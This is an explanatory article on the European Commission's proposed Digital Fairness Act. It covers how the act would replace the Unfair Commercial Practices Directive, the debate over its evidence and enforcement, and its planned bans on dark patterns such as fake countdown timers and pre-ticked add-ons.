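# The EU's Proposed Digital Fairness Act: Dark Patterns, AI Shopping Agents and the Rewriting of Consumer Law

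## What is the Digital Fairness Act, and which law would it replace?

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may advertise and sell to consumers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 11 November 2026. The act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling since 2005. It would keep the substance of that directive and add a chapter of new rules for digital markets, on matters from "dark patterns" (interface designs that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make) to software that shops on a consumer's behalf.

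In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first reactions, Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years. Much of the proposal, however, restates the 2005 law in a different legal form, and the new rules are hard to follow without knowing that law.

The Commission published the DFA proposal, COM(2026) 1100, on the same day as two others. COM(2026) 1110 is a simplification directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive (which covers information before a purchase and the right to withdraw from distance contracts) and the ePrivacy Directive (the law behind cookie banners). COM(2026) 1120 would replace the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation, under which national consumer authorities act together across borders. The three are easily confused in press coverage.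 For example, the fines of up to 6% of a company's annual global turnover are part of the enforcement reform, COM(2026) 1120, not the DFA, as *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) noted that day.

### Directive and regulation

An EU directive sets a result, and each member state then passes its own law to reach it. A shop in Kraków therefore follows the Polish statute that implements the UCPD, and a shop in Porto follows the Portuguese one. A regulation binds traders directly, in the same words in all 27 member states, without the need for a national statute.

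The difference between a directive and a regulation is smaller than usual for the UCPD, because it is a "maximum harmonisation" directive, which means national parliaments may not set weaker or stricter rules within its field. The rules are therefore nominally the same across the EU, but 27 legislatures wrote them into national law separately, and 27 sets of courts and authorities interpret them. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) attributes fragmentation and legal uncertainty to divergent national interpretations, a finding it takes from the Fitness Check, the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law.

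A second reason for choosing a regulation is that the Commission wants to enforce consumer law itself in some large cases, and it can only enforce rules that apply directly. The memorandum calls the switch to a regulation a legal precondition for this. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an article-by-article reading of the proposal, treats enforcement as the more important of the two reasons, which seems right given how much the UCPD had already harmonised. The regulation would not make the law completely uniform. The same blog notes that it would keep the UCPD's exceptions for financial services, immovable property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions (coach trips that turn out to be sales events).

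### From proposal to law

The proposal's file number is 2026/0356 (COD). "COD" means that it follows the ordinary legislative procedure, which gives equal say to the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. A parliamentary committee drafts amendments under a lead member, the rapporteur, and Parliament then settles its position. National officials and then ministers do the equivalent work in the Council. Negotiators from both institutions usually then meet the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must each approve. The law enters into force after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, and traders must comply from a later date set in the law.

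The DFA is at the very start of the legislative process. When the proposal came out, neither Parliament nor Council had taken a position on it. Both had asked for something similar, but that does not commit them to the Commission's text. Parliament called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page. The European Commission cites two further resolutions from 2025, and Council conclusions of February 2026 that recognised gaps in the existing rules.

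Any dates for the act's adoption and application are guesswork. The *Digital Fairness Act Timeline*, which a website devoted to the act compiled before the proposal appeared, lists negotiations in 2026 and 2027, possible adoption in late 2027 and application in stages between 2028 and 2030, all marked as speculative. Busch and colleagues rely on the same timeline when they state that the act should apply in full by 2030 at the latest. Under the proposal, the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. If the legislature adopted it in late 2027 and kept that period, traders would have to comply from around the end of 2028.

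### How the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive works

The UCPD covers what traders do towards consumers before, during and after a transaction. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, and the directive also applies to companies outside the EU if they target consumers in the EU. It contains few detailed instructions but sets out several tests of unfairness. An authority handling a complaint usually starts with the most specific test.

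Annex I of the directive is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The standard example is a carpet shop that advertises a closing-down sale when it has no plan to close. The authority only has to prove that the shop did this. It does not matter whether the carpets were good value or whether local people knew that the shop was not really closing.

If the practice is not on the list, the authority asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. A misleading action is a false or deceptive statement, such as a car dealer's claim that a used car has had one owner when it has had three. A misleading omission leaves out something the buyer needs to know, such as a compulsory cleaning fee missing from a holiday-home website that shows a nightly rate. An aggressive practice pressures the buyer through harassment, coercion or the abuse of a position of power. An example is an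 undertaker who presses a widow to choose the expensive coffin on the evening of her husband's death.

Unlike the blacklist, these tests require that the practice be likely to lead the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. EU law assumes that this consumer is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. Transactional decisions include whether to buy, what to pay and whether to keep a product. The dealer's lie about the number of owners meets the condition because buyers pay more for a car that has had only one, but a lie about the previous owner's dog probably does not.

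The general clause comes last and covers practices that the more specific rules miss. It prohibits a practice that falls short of "professional diligence", meaning the care and honesty one may reasonably expect of a trader in that line of business, and that also materially distorts, or is likely to distort, how consumers behave economically. Suppose a gym has new members sign on a tablet at the counter and gives them no chance to scroll through the contract. Even if the staff didn't lie to or pressure anyone, an authority could still try to challenge the practice under the general clause. It would have to argue both parts of the test, which takes time and invites litigation.

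### What would stay and what Chapter III would add

The DFA would keep all four parts of the UCPD: the general clause, the rules on misleading actions and omissions, the rules on aggressive practices, and the blacklist. Traders such as carpet shops, car dealers and undertakers would therefore be subject to a new law with largely the same content. The European Commission says that the level of protection would stay the same. References to the UCPD in other EU laws would be treated as references to the DFA.

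The additions are mainly in Chapter III, titled "digital fairness". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the chapter contains nearly twenty new obligations, and they are fairly specific, a change from the style of the 2005 law. Under the general clause, an influencer has to be as open as professional diligence demands in the given case, whereas Article 11 of the DFA would require the influencer to label each piece of paid promotion "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The blacklist would gain a new part listing ten deceptive interface designs. Article 29 would forbid traders from undermining the chapter by other means, including interface design.

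The DFA would give way to two other laws where their rules overlap: the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms and other intermediaries, and the KIDS Act, a separate September 2026 proposal on protecting children online. Busch's first impression, in Busch and colleagues, is that the DFA fits well into the existing framework and fills real gaps, such as virtual currencies in games. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, is less sure, noting in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the broad ban on manipulative interfaces overlaps with both existing consumer law and the Digital Services Act, and that different authorities enforce them.

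### Three changes to the basic concepts

Some of the most consequential changes are in the general part of the act, outside Chapter III.

Article 3(3) would make it explicit that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Suppose someone opens a video app intending to watch for five minutes and closes it three hours later without buying anything. If continuing to watch is not a transactional decision, a case against the app under the rules on misleading or aggressive practices fails, because whatever kept that person watching did not lead to such a decision. Yet businesses increasingly profit from keeping people engaged even when they buy nothing, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out.

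*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents Article 3(3) as consolidating a reading of the UCPD that had emerged over the years. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive does not bind courts, so a company could always argue that the Commission had read the directive too broadly. Article 3(3) would rule out that argument.

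The second change concerns vulnerability. Authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, but where it targets particularly vulnerable people, they can judge it from those people's perspective. Under the UCPD, the vulnerability must come from "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the DFA would refer to disability, age and credulity, and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The added phrase comes from the existing rules on aggressive practices, where it would apply to an undertaker who pressures a grieving widow over the choice of a coffin. Under the new wording, authorities would take her grief into account when assessing any kind of unfair practice, even if she was neither old nor credulous and the undertaker applied no pressure.

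Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not just from belonging to a category. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, asked in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a new definition of the average consumer that would reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. Academics asked in the DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) for the law to state that a trader breaches professional diligence by exploiting "digital asymmetry", roughly the advantage a company has over the people who use the interfaces it designs. Article 5(3) stops well short of both requests. It still treats vulnerable consumers as a special case, but broadens who counts as vulnerable.

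How much the provision covers depends on the words "of such gravity". Domínguez de Olazábal argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how a person responds to a sales technique, and that companies infer such weaknesses from the behaviour they observe. Bereavement is surely grave enough, but tiredness at the end of a night shift may well not be, even though a company whose app tracks when a user tends to give in could exploit that tiredness every week.

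Retailers object to the burden this would place on them. Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer at the German online retailers' association bevh, complains that traders would have to prove they did not know an advertising audience included customers who were vulnerable at that moment, and that nobody can say how they should know this with reasonable certainty (APA-OTS, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel*, 2026). The draft does limit the burden in places. For example, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the ban on certain personalised prices protects vulnerable consumers only if the trader knows of the vulnerability "with reasonable certainty", and that traders need not process extra personal data to find out. But Rudolph disputes the meaning of that standard, and a vulnerability that changes with circumstances is harder to know about than a date of birth.

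Under the third change, in Article 5(4)(c), any breach of a Chapter III obligation would be unfair in itself. Suppose a game sells a sword for 400 gems and never shows what 400 gems cost in euros. Under the UCPD, an authority would have to argue that the game left out important information and that the omission was likely to change what the average player bought. Chapter III would require the game to display the real-money value, so leaving it out would be unfair without further proof. The whole chapter would work much as the blacklist does. A point Domínguez de Olazábal makes about the blacklist supports this approach: existing law often prohibited deceptive design already, but regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the practices spread anyway. One drawback is that a trader who breaks a Chapter III rule without misleading anyone would still have committed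 an unfair practice.

A trader who breaches Chapter III acts unfairly, but it is less clear whether complying with it makes a trader's conduct fair. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether an addictive feature could still be unlawful under the general prohibition even if the trader provides the off switch that Chapter III requires, and she wants the answer written into the text. Otherwise, companies will presumably use the off switch as a defence.

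### A misleading title?

Sibony and colleagues call the act's name a misnomer because the DFA would govern commercial practices towards consumers offline, such as a carpet shop's poster, as well as online. They would have preferred "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation". They see no need for a political slogan in the title, since "digital fairness" is already the name of Chapter III and the recitals (the introductory paragraphs of an EU law) could add any further emphasis.

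The Commission's full title, which refers to fair practices "in the offline and digital single market", tends to support the scholars' point. A title does not change what a law covers, so the practical harm is small, mainly that a shopkeeper without a website might reasonably assume the act does not apply to them. The same scholars find a more substantial version of the problem in the text. The Commission would be able to update the digital part of the blacklist without a new law, but not the older part, which covers unfair practices on the high street. The scholars would extend the power to the whole list.

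### The new rules in outline

The groups of rules below follow the Commission's highlights, which *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026) reproduces. The legal commentary supplies further details.

| Subject | What the DFA would do |
| --- | --- |
| Deceptive design (Article 10) | Ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and blacklist ten specific designs |
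| Influencers (Article 11) | Require a clear label on each commercial communication; ban direct appeals to minors to buy |
| Personalised advertising (Article 12) | Ban advertising based on profiling that knowingly targets minors or uses sensitive data |
| Personalised prices (Article 13) | Ban prices based on profiling that are likely to harm people the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable |
| Video games and virtual currencies (Article 14 and others) | Require prices in real money; ban pay-to-win and pay-to-progress offers to minors |
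| Addictive design (Article 17) | Let consumers turn off features such as autoplay and engagement streaks |
| Event tickets | Require sellers with dynamic prices to show the current and the highest possible price in virtual queues |
| Subscriptions and free trials | Make cancellation easier; require express consent before a free trial becomes a paid contract |
| Customer service | Give consumers a right to communicate with a human |
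| AI shopping agents | Give consumers rights when software buys on their behalf |

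## Why did the Commission decide that existing consumer law fell short?

In May 2022, four and a half years before it proposed the Act, the Commission announced a "Fitness Check", its term for an evaluation of several related laws together. According to *Digital Fairness Act: A Necessary Safeguard or Unnecessary Duplication?*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, the aim was to find out whether three directives gave consumers a high level of protection online: the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which protects consumers against one-sided small print.

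The European Parliament asked for new law before the Commission had finished reviewing existing consumer law. Its resolution of 12 December 2023 on the addictive design of online services called for legislation against such design and for an end to the legal gaps on matters such as dark patterns. The resolution was a request, because only the Commission can propose EU laws, but it was awkward to ignore because Parliament votes on those proposals.

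On 17 September 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sent a mission letter telling Michael McGrath, her pick for commissioner for consumer protection, to develop a Digital Fairness Act. The Fitness Check, the evaluation on which the Commission now bases the law, is dated 3 October. Von der Leyen had therefore ordered the law before the public could read the evaluation or debate its evidence. The evaluation could still have informed her decision, because officials had been working on it for more than two years and she presumably knew roughly what was in it.

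### What the Fitness Check concluded

The evaluation covered the years 2017 to 2023. The European Commission concluded that all three directives were still necessary and that their broad principles had given businesses the certainty they needed, but also that consumer law contained gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affect consumers and businesses. These findings are easier to reconcile if a broad principle is clear in familiar cases and unclear in new ones. For example, traders know that a shop may not lie about a price, but they do not know whether an app may threaten to wipe out a user's 100-day streak until a court decides.

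The Commission found that the directives had only partly achieved their aims. According to the European Parliament's page on the act, it attributed this to insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty, a growing risk that member states would adopt different national rules, and a lack of incentives for traders to aim for the highest standard.

Harmful commercial practices online cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, according to the Commission's October 2024 summary, which the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *Commission evaluation shows the benefits and limitations of online consumer protection laws*. That is about €18 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. In its July 2025 call for evidence, the Commission said the figure is likely an underestimate because it leaves out lost time and harm to mental health.

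Business groups dispute the evidence. Wirtschaftsrat, a German business association, argues in a position paper (2026) that the period under review largely predates the practical effect of the DSA and the EU's AI Act. This is plainly right about the DSA, which has applied in full only since February 2024, so an evaluation that stops in 2023 could hardly measure its effects.

A second objection is weaker than it looks because it relies on an opinion that predates the DFA's impact assessment. In a joint industry letter of March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for digital companies, wrote that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence base for the DFA insufficiently robust. The board is the Commission's internal quality control for evaluations and impact assessments, so its criticism carries weight. But the opinion the letter cites dates from October 2024 and concerns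 the Fitness Check. It may well count against that evaluation, but it is not an opinion on the DFA's impact assessment.

### The public consultation

From July to 24 October 2025 the Commission asked the public what the new act should contain. Consumer organisations called for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for any. *Digital Fairness Act Newsletter* (Tamim, 2025) reported a surge of public feedback by early August. Gamers accounted for at least part of it, according to Anupriya Datta's Euractiv report of 4 August, *Gamers flood EU consultation*.

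Support for new law varied by subject. On digital contracts, which include subscriptions, only 27% of respondents wanted new binding rules and 7% thought no action was needed, according to *Digital Fairness Act: European Commission Publishes Responses to Consultation*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. About two thirds took neither position. The most popular measures for these contracts were easy cancellation, clearer information about automatic renewals and free trials, more control over ending a contract, and a right to ask for a person instead of a chatbot. The Commission has since proposed binding rules on cancellation, free trials and human contact. On prices, a quarter of those who wanted action favoured more transparency and a ban on dynamic pricing, where the price moves with demand. The DFA would require sellers of event tickets to be more open about dynamic pricing, but would not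 ban it.

These percentages do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and an organised group can send in thousands of answers on the one subject it cares about. The European Commission warns in its *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that the responses are not a representative sample of the EU population. The consultation is much more useful as a collection of complaints and proposals than as a measure of how many people support each view.

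### A year of delays

Parliament widened its request during 2025. It adopted a resolution on new commercial practices in the internal market on 8 May and another on protecting minors online on 26 November. By then its demands covered targeted advertising, influencer marketing, loot boxes (paid random rewards in games) and in-app currencies, as well as addictive design and dark patterns.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented the 2030 Consumer Agenda, its five-year plan for consumer policy. In it, the Commission promised a proposal in 2026 that would focus particularly on children and also simplify rules for businesses (SCL, *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda*, 2025).

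At the start of 2025 the Commission was aiming to publish the proposal in early 2026, according to MLex's *EU Digital Fairness Act set for early 2026*. By March 2025, Tamim was reporting a delay to mid-2026, and the Commission's 2026 work programme later scheduled it for the fourth quarter. A draft leaked a few days before the official text was published. By Monday 9 November, two days before publication, members of Parliament's consumer-protection committee were already criticising specific provisions.

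### How far can the €13.7 billion estimate be trusted?

Before it proposes a major law, the Commission compares the options in an impact assessment. One choice here was the act's legal form. Before the assessment's results were in, the Commission told members of Parliament that it might amend the existing directives, according to Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*. But it preferred a regulation if the act needed entirely new provisions, to avoid "27 different rules".

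On at least one point, the published act falls short of the option that the impact assessment favoured. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Article 12 of the DFA would cover only minors and the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The preferred option would presumably have prohibited an app from showing someone advertisements for expensive loans because their behaviour suggests they are short of money, but Article 12 probably would not, since EU data-protection law does not treat information about financial trouble as sensitive.

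The impact assessment's best-known figure is its estimate that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. "Detriment" here means what consumers lose through unfair practices, including the value of lost time.

The €13.7 billion figure is surprisingly large next to the €7.9 billion in the Fitness Check. The earlier figure was an estimate of all the financial harm that consumers suffer online, whereas the new one covers only the harm that the new measures would prevent. Even if the measures eliminated all the harm in the earlier estimate, €5.8 billion of the new figure would be unaccounted for. If they eliminated half of it, which is still optimistic for any consumer law, almost €10 billion would be unaccounted for.

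Lost time could account for the €5.8 billion gap. If an hour of a consumer's time is worth €10 (an illustrative value, not the Commission's), the gap corresponds to 580 million hours a year, or about an hour and a quarter for each person in the EU, which is plausible. But the total depends heavily on the assumed hourly value. The same lost time would be worth €2.9 billion at €5 an hour and €11.6 billion at €20. The gap could also exist because the €7.9 billion was a minimum and because online spending has probably grown since the Fitness Check.

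There are other reasons to treat the number with caution. Domínguez de Olazábal gives it for "the proposed measures", just after describing the DFA together with the enforcement and simplification proposals, so some of the benefit may come from the enforcement reform. If the estimate assumes the preferred option in full, it also includes the benefit of an advertising ban that the Commission left out. The estimate also measures the gain to consumers, not to society as a whole. When someone avoids a €10 subscription they never wanted, they gain €10 and the trader loses €10. Lost time is the clearest waste in the estimate, because nobody gains the hour a consumer spends trying to cancel, but it is also the least certain part.

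Unfair online practices probably cost Europeans billions of euros a year, and the package would probably prevent some of this. But the estimate is too sensitive to its assumptions to support the claim that the DFA itself is worth €13.7 billion a year.

### Would better enforcement have been enough?

Many opponents of the act think the EU has enough consumer law but does not enforce it enough. Peters (2026) made this case for CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* on the day the proposal appeared. Peters argued that the DSA, the Consumer Rights Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already deal with deceptive design, addictive design and personalised advertising, but that authorities have yet to enforce them consistently. A week earlier, the Commission had promised to concentrate on implementing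 existing laws. An article in Euronews (2025) had already proposed that the EU fix weak enforcement and the differences between member states before considering new rules.

The same dispute divided official advisers in Germany. In April 2026 an expert commission set up by the economics ministry called for a moratorium on EU digital legislation and advised the government not to support the DFA. In *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution* (2026), the country's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) disagreed and urged support for the DFA.

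The Commission's own statements lend the opponents some support. It identified insufficient enforcement as one of the causes of failure in the Fitness Check, and it conceded in its October 2024 summary that some of the harmful practices may already be illegal. At the launch, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen illustrated dark patterns with an online shop that falsely claims to have only five items left, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. The UCPD already prohibits false claims about availability, so the problem in her example is enforcement.

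Consumer groups reply that stronger enforcement can't fix gaps in the law. BEUC's *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* supports stronger enforcement but describes it as insufficient, because the Fitness Check confirmed that such gaps exist. Autoplay tests this argument better than fake scarcity does, because a video service that starts the next episode by itself makes no false claim and doesn't obviously harass or coerce anyone. An authority with ten times the staff would still have to persuade a court that the feature was unfair, and might lose.

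The DSA covers less than its defenders suggest. Its ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms, which leaves out a retailer that sells only its own goods on its own website. The ban also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, but the DSA Observatory's brief found that, over three rounds of assessments, they had largely avoided examining the risks of their own recommender systems and interfaces. An opponent of the DFA could fairly call this an enforcement failure too. The Commission criticised TikTok's recommender system as harmful about a week before it proposed the act, so existing law can evidently reach at least the biggest companies. Ströbele Romero reports that Domínguez de Olazábal draws the opposite lesson and asks why similar practices elsewhere in the digital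 economy should escape equally clear rules.

The Commission's answer is to pair the DFA with a new enforcement regulation. Central enforcement depends on the DFA's switch to a regulation, so those who want enforcement first need at least part of the DFA.

This answers only half of the objection. Central enforcement requires turning the existing directive into a regulation, but it does not require the new rules in Chapter III of the DFA. The EU could adopt the regulation and the enforcement reform without Chapter III, and see whether that was enough. Peters comes close to this position, conceding that a regulation might reduce differences between member states and supporting closer cooperation among authorities. The case for Chapter III therefore has to rest on gaps and legal uncertainty in existing law. That case is strong for autoplay, where the old tests fit badly, and much weaker for false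 claims about stock.

### The proposals for a deeper reform

Some academics think the problem goes deeper than gaps or weak enforcement. Natali Helberger, Hans-W. Micklitz and others developed the idea of "digital asymmetry" in a 2021 report for BEUC, *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, and turned it into detailed legal proposals in 2024. John Albert, Marijn Sax and Helberger restated those proposals for the DSA Observatory in May 2026.

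The academics start from the fact that an online trader designs the whole environment in which the consumer acts, observes what happens and adjusts it. Under both the UCPD and the DSA, the test is whether some influence impaired a particular decision. The academics consider this the wrong test for designs that wear people down over time. A shopping app might, for example, send one notification too many every evening for a year. Perhaps no single notification would distort a purchase, but by the end of the year the user may have a habit they never chose. The academics trace such designs to a conflict of interest between a company that profits from taking the user's time, attention and money and a user who wants to decide freely how to spend them.

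The academics proposed fundamental changes to the UCPD. They would rewrite its test of professional diligence and extend it to "digital commercial practices", meaning every influence and design that a consumer encounters online. They also wanted a ban on "hostile" design, which systematically subjects users to the company's interests, and a longer blacklist that would protect people of all ages.

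They would also reverse the burden of proof. If something indicated an unfair practice, the trader would have to explain it and disclose the relevant evidence. For example, users can document that an app offers them discounts mostly late at night, but only the company has the records that show whether it targets tired people or simply people who are awake. The company would have to produce those records.

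The Commission took up the parts that fitted the existing structure. The blacklist would gain the ten interface designs, and the Commission could add more through delegated acts, which let it amend parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Sibony and colleagues had advocated such a mechanism in earlier work. Any breach of Chapter III would be unfair in itself, so authorities would have less to prove in those cases. This would achieve some of what the academics wanted from a reversed burden of proof.

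The Commission kept the law's foundations, however, including the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers. Some members of Parliament reject that distinction. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, told the consumer-protection committee on 9 November that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk. Jeannette Baljeu, a liberal, made a similar point.

The Commission's caution is defensible. Almost every online business knows more about its interface than its customers do, so a ban on "exploiting digital asymmetry" would leave courts to work out which uses of that advantage are unfair. That could take years, and legal uncertainty was one of the faults the Commission set out to correct. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they cover only the practices they list. The academics' standard would be most useful against new designs that the rules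 don't list. For those, the DFA would rely on delegated acts and on the general clause that the Commission found too uncertain.

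## Which manipulative interface designs would be banned?

Article 10 of the DFA would ban manipulative designs in two ways. A general ban would cover any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, including designs that don't exist yet. A blacklist in a new Part III of Annex I would prohibit specific designs in all circumstances.

The general ban covers interfaces that a trader designs, organises or operates in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour, as quoted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Because of the word "likely", an authority would not have to show that an interface had actually affected anyone. "Material distortion", a term from the UCPD, means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision enough that they take a different transactional decision. Continuing to use a service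 would count as a transactional decision, so the ban could cover an interface that takes up people's time but not their money.

The ban would cover both deception and manipulation, and deception would be easier to prove. A button labelled "Continue" that also adds insurance to the basket deceives the buyer. If the site describes the insurance truthfully but offers it again on six successive pages, it deceives nobody, and the authority would have to argue that the site manipulates people.

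Any breach of Chapter III would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to prove a lack of professional diligence. It might still have to show a likely effect on consumers' economic behaviour, because the word "otherwise" can be read in two ways. If it means that deception and manipulation are themselves forms of material distortion, the authority would have to show that effect. If the three are separate grounds, manipulation would be enough.

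### What is on the blacklist?

The leaked draft listed ten designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Press coverage names five of them. The illustrative examples in the table do not come from the draft.

| Design | Example | Position under existing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False low-stock claims | A shoe shop shows "only 2 left" beside a pair of which it has 300 | The UCPD already prohibits false claims about availability |
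| Pre-ticked add-ons | An airline's booking page opens with the travel insurance box ticked | The Consumer Rights Directive lets the buyer reclaim the payment |
| Nagging pop-ups | A food-delivery app asks to send offers every time a user opens it, however often they refuse | The UCPD blacklists persistent unwanted solicitation, but its application to pop-ups is uncertain |
| Fake notifications | A dating app shows a new-message badge that leads to an advertisement for its premium plan | An authority can challenge it as a misleading action |
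| Free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions | A photo app charges €60 on the eighth day without asking again | Traders must give certain information before the purchase |

The Next Web's *EU moves to outlaw dark patterns and subscription traps* (2026) also lists the false stock claims, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups. It came out on the day of the official proposal but took its list from Euronews. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reported that the Commission's own statement that day confirmed a ban on false claims that a product is almost sold out. The other four bans rest on the leaked draft, and the published wording may differ. A trader checking a website for compliance would need the text of Part III itself for the exact wording and for the five designs that the coverage leaves out.

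For most of the designs in the table, the blacklist would make cases quicker to win without changing much about what is lawful. Nagging is the main exception. The older rules fit it poorly because it involves no false statement or hidden charge, and people can refuse every time. It is also the hardest of the five to define. The blacklist would need to draw a line somewhere between an app that asks once a year whether a user wants notifications, which is surely not nagging, and one that asks daily, which surely is.

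### A countdown timer under each layer

An online mattress shop might offer 20% off beside a ten-minute countdown that restarts whenever someone reloads the page. The UCPD's blacklist, which the DFA would carry over, already covers falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the buyer into a decision. An official could show that the claim was false by waiting eleven minutes and reloading the page, and the shop would struggle to explain any purpose for the clock other than hurrying buyers. The official would not have to show that the timer led to any sales.

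Now suppose the discount really does end at midnight, but the large, flashing red clock covers the line that gives the €89 delivery charge. Every statement on the page is true, so the entry on false deadlines does not apply. Unless another blacklist entry fitted, the authority would have to use the general ban and show that the page was likely to manipulate buyers or distort their behaviour. It could compare how people behave with and without the clock, or ask for the shop's own tests of the two versions. The shop would reply that a deadline is useful information. It would have a good case if the clock were the only possible problem, but a much weaker one if the clock hid the delivery charge.

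Some online shops use fake countdown timers even though the UCPD has prohibited this kind of lie for well over a decade, so blacklisting a design evidently does not eliminate it. In an inspection whose results the Commission published in January 2023, national authorities checked 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern. They found at least one kind in 148 shops, including fake countdown timers in 42. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping sites. They found countdown timers on about 360 sites, and on about 140 of those the timer was deceptive, for example because the offer was still available after the time ran out.

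### How far do dark patterns change what people choose?

In the best-known experiment, run in the United States for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 adults a dubious identity-theft protection plan that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. Acceptance rose to 25.8% in a mild version that preselected the accept button, marked it as recommended, and made people go through another screen to decline. It reached 41.9% in an aggressive version that added more screens and forced waiting.

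The mild version is more troubling for policy because, unlike the aggressive version, it did not make people angry. A company that annoys its customers may eventually lose business, but competition gives companies little reason to remove a design that doubles sign-ups without anyone minding.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were particularly effective, but "act now" messages did not make people more likely to buy. If an authority had to prove that a fake timer changed what people bought, the mattress shop could bring evidence that such messages often have no effect. The blacklist makes that argument irrelevant. Whether it should is debatable, but a false deadline has no legitimate use, so a ban places almost no burden on honest traders, even if the deadline rarely works.

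In a behavioural study that the European Commission published in 2022, researchers found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps they examined. They also ran an online experiment with several thousand people in six member states. Among those exposed to dark patterns, average consumers made choices that went against their own stated preferences about 47% of the time, and vulnerable consumers about 51%.

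The small difference between those two groups is probably the most useful result for the DFA, because it supports the members of Parliament who say that anyone can fall for these designs. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found strong evidence that people in all groups are susceptible, and only weak evidence that income, education or age makes much difference. Luguri and Strahilevitz did find that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild designs. Even so, a ban that protected only people the trader knew to be vulnerable would miss most of those affected, and Article 10 has no such limit.

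These experiments provide stronger evidence that dark patterns work than of how much a ban would save. Survey participants who see an unfamiliar offer once may behave differently from customers who have used the same shop for years and know where it hides the delivery charge. The American acceptance rates also come from one product and one sequence of screens, so they do not establish that dark patterns double sales in general.

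### The gap in the Digital Services Act

The wording of Article 10 closely follows Article 25 of the DSA, which also bans manipulative interfaces. The DSA ban applies only to online platforms, exempts most small ones, and excludes practices covered by the UCPD or the GDPR.

Article 25 covers little, although many people think of it as the EU's ban on dark patterns. It does not apply to an airline that adds pre-ticked insurance on its own booking site, because the site is not a platform. If the airline sold its tickets through a large online marketplace and the marketplace ticked the box, Article 25 would still not apply, because the UCPD already covers this way of selling to consumers. It also does not apply to a social network that hides the "reject" button on its request for consent to tracking, because the GDPR covers that. Article 25 can still protect businesses that use a platform, such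 as a small seller whom a marketplace steers towards paid promotion.

This explains how two opposing descriptions of the current law can both be accurate. A&L Goodbody, like CCIA Europe, argues that existing laws may already be sufficient, and points out that regulators are active in this area. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Digital Fairness in the EU* that the DSA only partially bans dark patterns and that gaps remain in consumer law. Some law applies to each of the three cases above, but the only general rule written for manipulative interfaces is in the DSA, and it applies to none of them.

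Article 10 would apply the same test to every trader with an online interface, from airlines to marketplaces. The DFA would also absorb a separate rule that the EU added to the Consumer Rights Directive in 2023, which covers dark patterns in financial services sold at a distance. The Commission's impact assessment records the removal of that rule, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

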